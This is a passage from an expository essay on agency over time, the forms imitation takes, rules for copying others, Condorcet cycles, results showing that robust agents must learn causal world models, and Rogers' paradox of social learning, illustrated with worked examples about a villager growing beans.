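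On this account, decisions about the future compensate for limited time, information and attention. Ferrero accepts that people who always deliberated perfectly would not need such decisions. They could still pursue long projects, because they could expect to reach the same conclusion each time they reconsidered.

### Is there a problem to solve?

Nefsky and Tenenbaum argue that Ferrero's conditions do not fit ordinary decisions. At noon, the person walking to Taco Hut probably knows better than she did at breakfast what she would enjoy, and she may know that she often changes her mind about lunch. She therefore fails at least one of the conditions, yet she seems perfectly autonomous if she just goes and eats the burrito. It would also be fine for her to reconsider on the way. She might otherwise spend the walk humming, so reconsidering would hardly waste her powers of deliberation.

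They think following through on a decision is usually very different from taking an expert's advice. They imagine someone who decides to take up tai chi and is then knocked out by a stray baseball. She wakes with no memory of the decision and no intention of signing up. Later she remembers that she made the decision, but not why, and signs up for that reason alone, treating her past self as an expert. But normally the intention persists until the person acts on it.

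In their view, there is no problem of diachronic autonomy. The person who eats the burrito is the same person who decided to eat it, so she is acting on her own freely formed intention. The problem arises only if we think of her earlier self as someone else who gives her orders. But if her earlier self were someone else, that person could only advise or pressure her, and could not form an intention for her to act on later. The problem therefore depends on treating her both as one agent who lasts through time and as a series of different agents. Millgram makes a related objection to Ferrero in another paper, drawing on Thomas Nagel's argument that someone who needs a special reason to care about her reasons at other times is not really a single agent who lasts through time.

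This is a convincing account of why the action is hers, but it doesn't settle whether the woman among the boxes should reopen her choice of house. Nefsky and Tenenbaum do not claim that decisions never give people reasons to follow through. Ferrero's conditions are sensible guidance for her, since she has grounds to trust her judgement in March more than her judgement now. They are less plausible as a standard for every decision about the future. Ferrero concedes that many ordinary decisions fall short of his standard, but the lunch decision does not seem defective at all.

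Nefsky and Tenenbaum also reject Bratman's attempt to extend his argument from a single time to a stretch of time. In an earlier paper, he proposed a requirement that they state roughly as follows:

A person ought not to combine these three things: an earlier intention to do X now, a confident belief ever since that their grounds adequately support that intention, and a failure to do X now.

The brackets let a person comply either by doing X or by changing her view of the grounds. Sartre's young man violates the requirement when he shuffles, since he still thinks he had adequate grounds for staying with his mother.

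Bratman argued that someone who shuffles lacks a unified point of view over time. Nefsky and Tenenbaum answer with the example of a customer who thinks a red shirt and a blue shirt are equally good. He asks for the red one, then the blue, then the red again, then the blue. He is indecisive, but he has thought throughout that either shirt will do, so his point of view has stayed the same. They see no reason why it should matter if he goes out for lunch between two of these changes. On this view, the young man's shuffling is not a failure of self-governance either. They grant that acting with oneself over time may resemble acting with others, but they do not think the resemblance supports a rule against shuffling if there is only one agent.

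Shuffling can still be a mistake for more ordinary reasons. If the young man changed his mind every week, he would be little use to his mother or to the Free French, and both matter to him. The woman who is moving may lose a deposit if she switches between two equally good houses. Preparing for a plan gives people further reasons to keep to it, which Bratman calls the "snowball effect". These ordinary reasons explain why stability is usually worthwhile, but they don't apply to every change of mind, whereas Bratman's norm was meant to.

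### Whether agents have to be unified

Bratman argues that lasting policies about what counts as a reason can speak for a person because they hold her life together. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, questions whether holding a life together gives a policy this authority, since a cover holds a book together without speaking for it. He also doubts that a human agent has to be unified for a whole lifetime.

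Millgram describes humans as "serial hyperspecialisers", who adapt closely to one way of life and sometimes have to leave it for another. His example is a philosophy professor in 1930s Germany who has a policy of taking his old supervisor's advice, ignoring outlandish rumours and keeping politics out of career decisions. These policies have served him well. Then the government bars him from his post and makes him wear a yellow star. His supervisor tells him that things are bound to get better, and the rumours are about what is happening to people who have been arrested. His policies now put him in danger, and he could not have planned for something he did not foresee. Millgram concludes that plans and policies can supply at most half of a theory of human agency. The other half would have to explain how people cope when their policies fail.

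Millgram also asks where the policies come from. Bratman requires that a policy not conflict with a person's other policies of the same kind if it is to represent where she stands. But children may copy policies from their parents, television and their friends, and there is no reason to expect these to be consistent. If a child sorts out the conflicts herself, the theory relies on her having a standpoint of her own before it has explained how she gets one. If she can't sort them out, few of her policies will meet the requirement. Millgram adds an objection from the Romantics, who thought that people need conflicting attitudes to mature.

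Bratman calls Millgram's paper "a deep challenge" in a note to *Rational Planning Agency*. It challenges stability more than it challenges the other two norms. The professor has to abandon his old policies, but if he decides to leave Germany, he will still need papers, money and a route, and his arrangements will still have to fit together. Bratman also allows people to abandon plans when they learn something important. The remaining disagreement is whether such a break interrupts a person's self-governance or is a normal part of how human agents live.

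### Reading coherence into one's past

A person who has lost her old goals needs a way to find new ones. The blogger tsvibt suggests in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* that people often derive them from their own past behaviour. They ask, in effect, what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve by acting as they did, and then adopt the answer as a goal. The coherence is fictitious because the earlier behaviour may have come from reflexes, habits or accidents. This reverses the order in Bratman's examples, where someone makes a plan and then acts on it.

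One possible example is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In one study, participants were much more willing to put up a big, ugly sign in their front yard if someone had earlier asked them to display a small one with a similar message. They may have concluded from displaying the small sign that they cared about the cause. The evidence is mixed, according to the post, because doing something good for a cause sometimes makes people feel free to act against it later.

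The main weakness of the hypothesis is that it does not explain how people choose between interpretations of their behaviour. The post suggests that infants, who pay special attention to snakes, might later take this as a sign that snakes are dangerous, but it also raises the question of why they would not decide that snakes are good to eat. Because the hypothesis can explain either result, it predicts very little. It does differ from the view that people only pretend to have values to impress others, because someone who has really adopted a goal should continue to pursue it when nobody is watching.

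The hypothesis also overlaps with imitation. A villager might copy her neighbours' planting for years, conclude that she must care about growing her own food, and start saving seed, which none of them does. Saving seed would be evidence that she had acquired the goal, since someone who was only copying would have no reason to do more than her neighbours. Children can also work out goals from what their parents do, so people can interpret others' past behaviour as well as their own.

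### What coherence is for

Raemon recommended coherence partly because it makes it easier to bargain with one's future self. A commenter on his essay, edoarad, thought the main value of coherence was in clearing up confusions, keeping different parts of one's thinking connected, and making good choices quickly with limited reasoning ability. To edoarad, consistency meant being able to commit to future actions, and this seemed more like a trade between parts of the present self, some with more votes than others, than a trade with a later self. The commenter added that people can also become consistent by being accountable to others or by putting constraints in their surroundings, which is closer to what Ulysses did.

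Raemon replied that he had meant to give only the reasons he was most confident in and could explain quickly. He agreed that coherence helps in the moment. A person whose goals conflict has to divide her attention between them, which is stressful and wastes effort. His first guess was that conflicting goals are more harmful in the moment, while inconsistency is more harmful over time.

After rereading the essay, edoarad suspected that Raemon's main concern was with other people, who can more easily understand and rely on someone whose reasoning makes sense to them. Bratman's objection to bargains with oneself doesn't apply to this kind of trust. If the woman abandons the move in June, her March self won't be there to complain, but her sister will, and may be slower to rely on her plans next time.

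## Forms of imitation, and whether a copier's choices are coherent

A villager who copies her neighbours' choices can still plan around those choices, and her sister can still rely on her plans. Whether her choices are coherent depends on what she copies and from whom.

### Five ways to follow a neighbour

Suppose she watches a neighbour soak his beans overnight, tap the bowl twice and plant at dawn. Her fingers may start tapping without her noticing. This is *automatic mimicry*, which needs no goal. In *Cognitive culture*, Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues describe a similar process in animals, called response facilitation, in which seeing an act makes the observer more likely to perform it.

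She might instead soak, tap and plant exactly as he did. This is *imitation of a method*, and psychologists usually keep the word "imitation" for it. If she learns from him only that wet beans sprout sooner, and wraps hers in a damp cloth, she is copying the result, which psychologists call *emulation*. Horner and Whiten's (2005) *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* points out that an emulator has to work out what causes what, while someone who imitates the method can succeed without fully understanding it.

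*Conformity* means doing something because most people do it. Someone who copies a neighbour picked at random will also tend to do the common thing, so Rendell and colleagues reserve the term "conformist bias" for a tendency stronger than random copying would produce. Suppose a villager watches three neighbours, and two of them soak their beans. If she copies at random, she will soak hers with probability 2/3. If she is a conformist, the probability will be higher, say 5/6. If 60% of a large village soak their beans and everyone learns from three others in this conformist way, 62.4% will do so in the next generation. Under random copying, the expected share would stay at 60%.

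The fifth way, *deference to a person*, need not involve copying. If she asks her neighbour what to do, he may tell her not to soak her beans, even though he soaks his own, because her field is wetter than his.

Nobody can decide to mimic people automatically, but a decision to "do what the neighbours do" could mean any of the other four forms of imitation, and it could also commit her to tapping the bowl.

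### Copying steps that do nothing

Horner and Whiten studied this last possibility with a puzzle box. It had one hole in the top, covered by a bolt, and another in the front, covered by a door. A human demonstrator tapped the bolt, removed it and pushed a metal rod into the top hole, where it hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened the door, put the rod in the front hole and pulled out a reward. Only the steps at the front were needed. Horner and Whiten used an opaque version of the box and a clear one, in which an observer could see the barrier stop the rod.

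The study tested twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and sixteen children aged three and four in Scottish nurseries. Half of each group began with the opaque box and half with the clear one. The table shows the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Group | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque then clear | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear then opaque | 0% | 8% |
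| Children, opaque then clear | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear then opaque | 75% | 80% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when the box was opaque, but mostly dropped it when a clear box let them see what the step did. Those that began with the clear box seem to have applied what they had learned to the opaque one. The children copied the step with both boxes. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying. In the main study she therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward and left the room, but they still copied the step.

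*Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (Call, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2005) found a similar difference, with chimpanzees mainly reproducing results and children often reproducing actions. One reason for caution about Horner and Whiten's comparison is that the demonstrator was human, the same species as the children but not the chimpanzees.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this behaviour overimitation and tried to stop it. They first trained children aged three to five to pick out needless steps, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children then watched an adult use needless steps to get a toy turtle out of a box. They copied these steps despite the training, and continued even when the adult told them to copy only what was necessary.

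*'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, describes another of these experiments, in which the adult performed the useless steps on a second container. Children copied the steps when a bridge joined this container to the one with the reward, but performed them no more often than at baseline when the bridge was broken. The children were alone at the time and had been told not to do anything "silly and extra".

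### Why children copy them

Lyons and colleagues attribute over-imitation to distorted beliefs about causes. On their account, a child who sees an adult do something deliberately believes the action is part of how the object works, and warnings come too late to undo this belief. The broken bridge result supports this account, because children gave up the useless steps when those steps could only have worked without physical contact. In Medical Xpress' *Humans appear hardwired to learn by 'over-imitation'* (2007), Lyons warns that watching an adult do something wrong can make it much harder for children to do it right.

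But some children copy steps that they consider pointless. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used familiar objects so that the children were unlikely to be confused. Sixty-two per cent of the children copied a needless step at least once, and older children did so more often. Afterwards, the children who had copied a step rated it as more irrational than those who had left it out did.

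A second explanation is that children see the whole sequence as the proper way to do the task. Hoehl and colleagues report that children object when a puppet leaves out a useless step, and some call its behaviour wrong. Children copy a useless step less often when doing so would make the experimenter lose a valued object, so they seem to weigh this norm against others.

Children may also copy to get along with the adult. In an experiment by Nielsen and Blank, two adults opened a container, one using useless steps and the other not. One then left, and children tended to use the method of whichever adult had stayed. But a wish to please the adult does not easily explain why children correct a puppet, unless they also think everyone ought to do the task her way.

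A fourth suggestion is that children treat adults as teachers, but children also copy useless steps when no one is teaching them. Hoehl had earlier found that five-year-olds copied such steps about as often from a stranger who never spoke to or looked at them as from a friendly adult. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had someone pose as a visitor and open it. Most of the children who watched, and most of the adults, copied every useless step without knowing they were in an experiment.

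Hoehl and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning and social motives both contribute, in proportions that depend on the situation. This fits the evidence better than any single explanation, because social motives alone can't easily explain the broken bridge, and some children called a step silly and still copied it, which is hard to attribute to confusion. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* adds that children copied kind and unkind adults equally at first, but preferred the kind ones once they knew of more than one way to do the task.

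These explanations attribute different goals to the same behaviour. A child who copies the useless step may want only the sticker and be pursuing it inefficiently because they misunderstand the box, or may want to open the box in the proper way and be doing that well. A single attempt would look the same in either case, but the bridge and the puppet help to distinguish the two goals because they change what the useless step can achieve.

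### Rules for copying

An adult who decides to copy can choose an explicit rule:

- *Copy one person.* Grow whatever a particular neighbour would grow.
- *Copy the majority.* Of any two options, take the one that more neighbours prefer.
- *Copy whoever did best.* Look at last year's results and do what the most successful neighbour did.
- *Copy in proportion.* If a neighbour did better, switch to her choice with a probability that grows with the size of her advantage.

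The last rule comes from the economist Karl Schlag. In *Why imitate, and if so, how?* (Schlag, 1998), everyone chooses repeatedly from the same actions, whose payoffs are partly luck. Between choices, each person sees what one other person did and how it turned out, and has no memory of earlier rounds. Let x be her own payoff, y the other person's, and α and ω the lowest and highest payoffs possible. The rule is then

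P(switch) = (y − x)/(ω − α) if y > x, and 0 otherwise.

If harvests range from 0 to 10 and hers was 3, she switches with probability 0.7 after seeing a harvest of 10 and 0.1 after seeing a harvest of 4.

In a 1996 working paper, Schlag asked which rules never lower the population's average expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the odds attached to each action. Schlag proved that any such rule must work by copying, because an action that the learner hasn't seen anyone take might be the worst available. The proof assumes that the learner is as likely to observe a given neighbour as that neighbour is to observe her. Among these rules, the proportional rule achieves the largest expected improvement. Other rules tie with it, including one under which the learner ignores the neighbour's payoff and is more likely to switch the lower her own payoff was. The proportional rule is the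 only one of the tied rules under which she never copies somebody who did worse.

The alternative of always copying a neighbour who did better fails the test because the neighbour may only have been lucky. Suppose a safe bean always yields 3, while a risky bean yields 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The risky bean yields more on average, at 4. The table shows how likely a grower of one bean is to switch after observing a grower of the other.

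| Rule | Safe to risky | Risky to safe |
|---|---|---|
| Always copy someone who did better | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Copy in proportion | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |

Under the first rule, more people switch to the worse bean than to the better one, and Schlag shows that everyone in a very large population would end up growing the worse bean. Under the proportional rule, more people switch to the better bean, because the rule takes into account the size of the advantage, and the better, riskier bean wins less often but by more.

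Even when an imitator can observe two neighbours, always copying the more successful one is a mistake. Schlag (1999), in *Which One Should I Imitate?*, shows that the best rules sometimes copy the second most successful, though less often than the most successful.

The proportional rule is best only among rules without memory, and a villager who kept records for several years might do better. The rule also assumes that her neighbours' payoffs are measured on the same scale as her own. If they want different things from a bean than she does, she can't decide whom to copy just by asking whose harvest was best.

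### A majority that goes in circles

Suppose that her three neighbours, Hanna, Ivo and Mira, disagree about three kinds of bean:

| Neighbour | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna | A | B | C |
| Ivo | B | C | A |
| Mira | C | A | B |

The villager has no opinion of her own about the beans. She starts with seed of kind C, and a trader offers her a series of exchanges for 1 coin each. Any of her neighbours would pay a coin to exchange a bean for one they like better. She accepts an exchange whenever most of them would.

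| Gives up | Gets | In favour | Against | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | Hanna, Ivo | Mira | 1 |
| B | A | Hanna, Mira | Ivo | 2 |
| A | C | Ivo, Mira | Hanna | 3 |

She now has the seed she started with and 3 fewer coins, and the trader can start again. This is the same money pump as in the example of the professor's three contracts, but here Hanna, Ivo and Mira each have a coherent ranking, and each would refuse one of the three exchanges. The cycle appears only when the villager combines their rankings pair by pair. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician and philosopher.

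Majority preferences only sometimes form a cycle. Three neighbours can rank three beans in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If each neighbour's ranking were random and independent of the others', the chance of a cycle would be 1 in 18. With three neighbours, a cycle requires every bean to be somebody's last choice. If the beans differ only in when they ripen, and each neighbour likes a bean less the further it ripens from their ideal date, the bean that ripens second is nobody's last choice, so the villager can follow the majority without choosing in a cycle.

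She can also avoid the cycle by copying one coherent neighbour. If she copies Hanna, she exchanges C for B and B for A, and then refuses to exchange A for C. She has paid 2 coins, but she has the bean Hanna likes best. If she copies Ivo, she pays 1 coin for B and stops.

This protection lasts only while she keeps the same model. Suppose she copies Hanna until she has A, then switches to copying Ivo. He prefers C to A, so she pays a third coin and is back where she began. She lost the money because she switched from Hanna's ranking to Ivo's. In the terms used for preferences, her choices were coherent at each time but not stable over time. Changing models may still be sensible. If she had learned that Hanna's soil was quite different from hers, she would have paid the third coin to correct a mistake. Someone who changes models every week without learning anything is more like the young man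 who shuffles between his mother and the Free French.

Thornley's policy of never taking anything worse than an option already turned down is another way to avoid the problem. The villager has no preference among A, B and C, but she prefers C to C with 3 coins less. At the third offer, she would remember that she once had C and had paid nothing, and she would refuse. She would then keep A, having paid 2 coins, and she does not prefer C at no cost to this outcome. Refusing means going against the majority, so she can follow her neighbours safely only where her own preferences leave the choice open.

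### Does she only want to match?

One could argue that the majority-copier was coherent all along, because she wanted only to choose as her neighbours would, whichever bean that meant. She did so all three times, so on this description her 3 coins bought three successful matches.

This defence is too easy as it stands, because one can describe any behaviour, including the twitching machine's, as maximising something. A description is therefore not supported merely by fitting her three exchanges. It explains them only if it also predicts what she would do in other circumstances.

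"Wanting to match" could mean at least two things. She may want to *have* the bean her neighbours favour. In that case she wasted the 3 coins, since she ended with the bean she started with. No bean would satisfy her anyway, because for each of the three a majority prefers another. Or she may want each *act of choosing* to agree with the majority, whatever bean she ends up with. Then she doesn't mind spending the coins, and she should be glad if the trader comes back.

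These two wishes lead to different behaviour. Someone who wanted a particular result would be annoyed when she noticed what had happened and would look for a better rule. Someone who wanted the agreement itself would make the same round of choices again, and might pay to find out how her neighbours would vote on a fourth bean. She would also change her choices if the neighbours changed their minds, even after an excellent harvest. The children who objected when a puppet left out a useless step gave evidence of the second wish, because they seemed to care about the step itself and not only about its result.

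Most people who copy their neighbours probably want neither of these things for its own sake. The woman in the village matches her neighbours to get a decent harvest. Her policy of copying saves her time, though its errors occasionally lose her a coin. Her decision to adopt that policy can be coherent even if some of the choices it produces are not. But once she knows about the trader, she has a reason to change the policy that a person who wanted only to match would not have.

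### Copying an opponent

The trader exploited the villager by offering exchanges, but a cleverer opponent might exploit a copier by letting her copy him. The economists Peter Duersch, Jörg Oechssler and Burkhard Schipper became interested in this possibility after an experiment in which people played against computer programs in a simulated market. On average, people easily beat every program except one, which copied whoever had earned more in the previous round.

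Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Unbeatable imitation*, study the rule that did badly with the risky bean, but in a setting where the danger is a clever opponent instead of luck. They consider symmetric two-player games, where both players have the same options and the same payoffs for using them. The game repeats forever. If the opponent earned strictly more than the imitator in the last round, the imitator copies the opponent's last move. Otherwise she repeats her own.

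In their 2010 working paper, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper assume that this opponent knows exactly what the imitator will do, never makes a mistake, is infinitely patient and cares only about the total by which he beats her. If his total lead is limited even in an endless game, the imitator isn't subject to a money pump. If it can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round, they call imitation "essentially unbeatable".

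The game of chicken shows how the imitator limits her losses. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The numbers are the payoffs to the imitator and the opponent, in that order.

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Imitator goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the imitator starts by swerving, the opponent can go straight and gain a lead of 3, but the imitator goes straight from the next round onwards. The opponent then can't increase his lead, because both players get 0 if he keeps going straight, and he earns less than the imitator in any round in which he swerves.

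In rock-paper-scissors, the imitator's opponent can gain without limit. If she starts with rock, he plays paper. She then copies paper and he plays scissors, then she copies scissors and he plays rock. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, his lead grows by 2 every round.

Duersch and colleagues prove that, when the number of moves is finite, an opponent can do this only if the game contains a cycle of this kind. He gains only by playing a move that beats the imitator's current one. She plays that move in the next round, so to gain again he needs another move that beats it. Deliberately losing a round doesn't help him, because she won't copy a losing move and he could have tied by matching hers. With finitely many moves, he can keep gaining only if he eventually reuses one, so the game must contain a set of moves in which each is beaten by another in the set. Without such a set,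 the imitator sooner or later reaches a move that nothing beats and stays there.

A game with only two moves can't contain such a cycle, since each move would have to beat the other. The working paper also shows that an imitator's opponent can't gain much in many games that economists study, such as competition between two firms over price or output, contributions to a public good and arms races. Suppose two growers, one of them an imitator, sell the same beans at the same market price. As long as the price is above the cost of growing the beans, the grower who sells more earns more. The opponent can get ahead by selling more, but the imitator then does the same and the price falls. Once the price equals the cost, the opponent can't get ahead again, because selling more would push the price below cost and he would lose more than the imitator, while selling less would raise the price above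 cost and he would earn less than the imitator.

By that point neither grower is making any money. "Unbeatable" means only that the imitator doesn't fall far behind her opponent. In ten rounds of chicken against someone who always goes straight, she gets 1 point and he gets 4. If he had swerved every time, she would have copied nothing and kept swerving, and both would have finished with 30 points.

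## Robust agency, and when copying does as well

An imitator can earn very little even if she never falls far behind her opponent, for example in the game of chicken. Robust agency requires more than keeping up, since a robust agent should succeed at new challenges, including ones that defeat the people around her. Whether a copier can do this depends on what has changed and on how the people she copies learned what they know.

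### Where common wisdom runs out

Raemon lists five kinds of situation in which instinct and common wisdom often aren't enough:

- A person expects her environment to change, so that the usual strategies stop working.
- Her plans are complicated and without precedent, or she will meet many edge cases, which are unusual cases that the common rule was not made for.
- She has to coordinate with others, and no reliable way of doing so exists yet.
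- She expects common wisdom to be wrong in some particular respect.
- She wants to do better than common wisdom, perhaps because she is competing with people who follow it.

Several of these leave a copier with nothing useful to copy. A villager who wants to grow a crop that nobody nearby has grown has no neighbour to copy. If the village needs a rota for a new well and nobody has drawn one up, copying the neighbours means waiting as they do, though once there is a rota, copying keeps it going. And someone who takes the same beans to the same market in the same week as everyone else may get the same price but is unlikely to get a better one.

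Someone who expects common wisdom to be wrong in a particular respect has a weaker reason to stop copying. A villager who knows where custom is wrong can depart from it there and still follow it by default elsewhere.

Change is the most general reason, because it could undermine any custom, and it is the one Raemon relies on most. He writes that common wisdom "can't handle the 20th century, let alone the 21st", and tells his readers that their environment is almost certainly unpredictable enough for them to benefit from a coherent approach to new problems. But he doesn't say how fast things must change before custom becomes the worse guide, or how to tell whether someone has coped with the change. Formal work answers both questions under simplifying assumptions.

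### Regret and distribution shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, measure how well an agent copes by her *regret*, which is the expected utility she loses by not following the best available policy:

δ = EU(best policy) − EU(her policy)

When frost has a probability of 0.3, the gardener who plants early gets 7 instead of 6, so her regret is 0. If she moves to a valley where the probability is 0.5 and still plants early, her regret is 6 − 5 = 1.

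Her move is an example of a *distribution shift*, a change in how likely various circumstances are. Richens and Everitt study the shifts that someone could produce by intervening in the process behind those circumstances. A glasshouse fixes one variable by keeping the frost out whatever the weather. A heater changes a variable by raising the temperature three degrees. These interventions are *local*, which means that what they do to a variable depends only on that variable's own value. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another otherwise.

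An agent is robust to a given set of shifts, at a given tolerance, if her regret stays within that tolerance after every shift in the set, without a period of trial and error in the new conditions. Robustness is therefore relative to the shifts and tolerance chosen. For example, a gardener may be robust to frost but not to slugs.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent who is robust to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of her circumstances. A causal model here consists of a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It contains more information than correlations alone. For example, barometer readings are correlated with storms, but only a causal model implies that moving the needle won't bring rain.

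Suppose an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions. The theorem says that, for almost all decision problems that meet two assumptions, her choices alone determine the whole causal model of the variables that influence her utility. If her regret is small, at most δ, her choices determine an approximate model whose errors are at most proportional to δ, though some weak causal links may be missing from it. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies under these interventions, both for her goal and for any other goal concerning the same variables.

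One of the two assumptions is that the agent's decision does not affect the circumstances that matter to her. This holds for the gardener, since planting beans doesn't change the weather, but it fails in most problems where an agent repeatedly acts and changes her surroundings. Richens and Everitt expect that this restriction mainly simplifies the proof. The other assumption is that the best choice depends on the circumstances. If planting late were best in every climate, a gardener could be robust by always planting late, even if she knew nothing about the climate.

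"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the harvests but never their average. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Having to find out would make her task harder, so she would still need all the knowledge she needs here.

The result covers only part of what Raemon means by robustness. The shifts change the probabilities of a fixed set of variables but not what the agent wants, and an unprecedented plan may involve something outside that set.

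### Reading the model off her choices

In the proof, an investigator questions the agent, as an expert, about imaginary cases. In the gardener example, suppose frost is more common under a clear sky than under cloud, and the investigator knows the gardener's utilities but nothing about the weather.

He describes a season in which, with probability q, someone clears the sky. Otherwise someone covers the garden so that frost can't reach it. She knows q, but not which of the two will happen. If r is the probability of frost under a cleared sky, then frost has an overall probability of qr. Planting early is worth 10(1 − qr) and planting late is worth 6, so the two are equal when qr = 0.4. At q = 0 she plants early. As he raises q, she switches at some point to planting late. If she switches at q = 0.8, he can infer that

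r = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

Frost is rarer under cloud, and she would plant early even if the sky were certain to be cloudy. So the investigator mixes cloud with certain frost. With probability q someone covers the sky with cloud, and otherwise they freeze the garden. The overall probability of frost is then qs + (1 − q), where s is the probability of frost under cloud. This must again be 0.4 when she switches, so if she switches at q = 2/3, then s = 0.1.

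Changing the sky from cloudy to clear therefore raises the probability of frost from 0.1 to 0.5, so the sky is a cause of frost. Similar questions about an ordinary season would give a probability of frost of 0.3, which implies that the sky is clear half the time, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. He has recovered the graph and all its probabilities using only the gardener's answers of "early" or "late".

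In general, the proof starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works back to their causes, then to the causes of those. A gardener with some regret may switch a little too soon or too late, making the investigator's estimates correspondingly inaccurate. Richens and Everitt also ran the procedure on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables to see how its errors varied with the agent's regret.

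### Plans with several steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The agent is given different goals in the same environment. A goal might be to reach one state and then another, or else to achieve some alternative. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

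Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and let δ now be a failure rate, so that she achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability. Her policy then determines an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of this estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, an agent who handles 51-step goals perfectly yields an estimate within 0.1 of the truth. An agent who succeeds at half the best possible rate yields an equally accurate estimate if the goals have 101 steps. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have learned a good deal about the world if she can pursue very long plans.

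The proof again relies on forced choices, this time between two incompatible goals. Suppose a gardener is about to sow 50 beans and must aim either for at least 30 seedlings or for fewer than 30. Her choice shows which outcome she thinks is more likely, and repeating the choice with different thresholds narrows down the chance that a bean will sprout.

The result does not apply to *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that they can reach with their next action. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything about these probabilities from the policy of an optimal myopic agent. They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

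Coping with changed circumstances takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar ones. If two things always change together, a planner may never need to know which causes the other until somebody intervenes on one of them. The 2025 proof also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of the world. A later preprint, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), considers agents that can't.

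Neither theorem shows that an agent reasons with her model. Richens, Abel and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, and make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. So an agent's good policy could still depend on other people's knowledge.

### Can the neighbours do the knowing?

Suppose the villager copies a neighbour who is robust to changes in the weather, has a field like hers and wants the same things from it. When frost becomes more likely, he switches to planting late, and so does she. Her policy responds to the weather exactly as his does, so their regret is the same. If the investigator questioned her about imaginary seasons and let her consult the neighbour before each answer, the investigator would recover the same causal model from her answers as from the neighbour's.

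Whether this makes her robust depends on what we count as the agent. Kenton and colleagues counted the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that made it. We could likewise count the villager and her neighbour as one system, which is robust to the weather. But if we count the neighbour as part of her surroundings, his choice is another variable that can change. Richens and Everitt explicitly include such variables, which do not affect the result themselves but carry information about something that does.

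An intervention can change the neighbour's behaviour without changing the weather. If he breaks his leg and plants late in an ordinary year, she plants late too and gets 6 instead of 7. Richens and Everitt also count the loss of a source of information as a shift, so she must also manage when he moves away. If she then tosses a coin to decide when to plant in an ordinary year, her expected utility is 6.5 and her regret is 0.5.

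A pure copier can therefore be robust to changes in the weather but still vulnerable to changes in the people she copies. To be robust to both, she would have to know why his planting date is a good guide and what to do without it. By the theorem, she would then have learned a causal model too. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who can't experiment on them. She needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A junior colleague who copied her every decision would do as well on that ward, but only while she was there to copy.

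Some knowledge is just as useful when people copy it as when they work it out themselves. *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* gives the example of Pythagoras' theorem. People who have only learned the formula get the same correct answers as people who have proved it. The proof becomes useful when circumstances change, because it shows that the formula depends on the surface being flat. The formula fails for a large triangle drawn on a globe, and someone who hasn't learned the proof may not realise this.

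### Rogers' paradox

The villager's neighbour might himself be copying somebody. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, asked what happens as copying spreads through a population. He modelled an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, whose environment is always in one of two states, with a different right behaviour for each. Some snerdwumps learn directly which behaviour is right, though the learning itself lowers their fitness. The others copy a random member of the previous generation.

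Suppose the right behaviour has a payoff of 10, the wrong one has a payoff of −10, and learning directly reduces the payoff by 3. Direct learners always find the right behaviour, so they average 7. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability u and leaves the environment equally likely to be in either of its two states. Behaviour learned before the disturbance is as likely to be right as wrong, so its average payoff is 0.

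A copier's behaviour always goes back to someone who learned it directly. If a share p of the population copies, the probability that this happened t generations ago is p^(t−1)(1 − p), and the probability that nothing has disturbed the environment since is (1 − u)^t. Adding up over all values of t gives the copiers' average:

10(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

With u = 0.1, the results are as follows.

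| Share who copy | Copiers' average | Learners' average |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 9.0 | 7 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 7 |
| 74% | 7.0 | 7 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 7 |
| Almost everybody | Near 0 | 7 |

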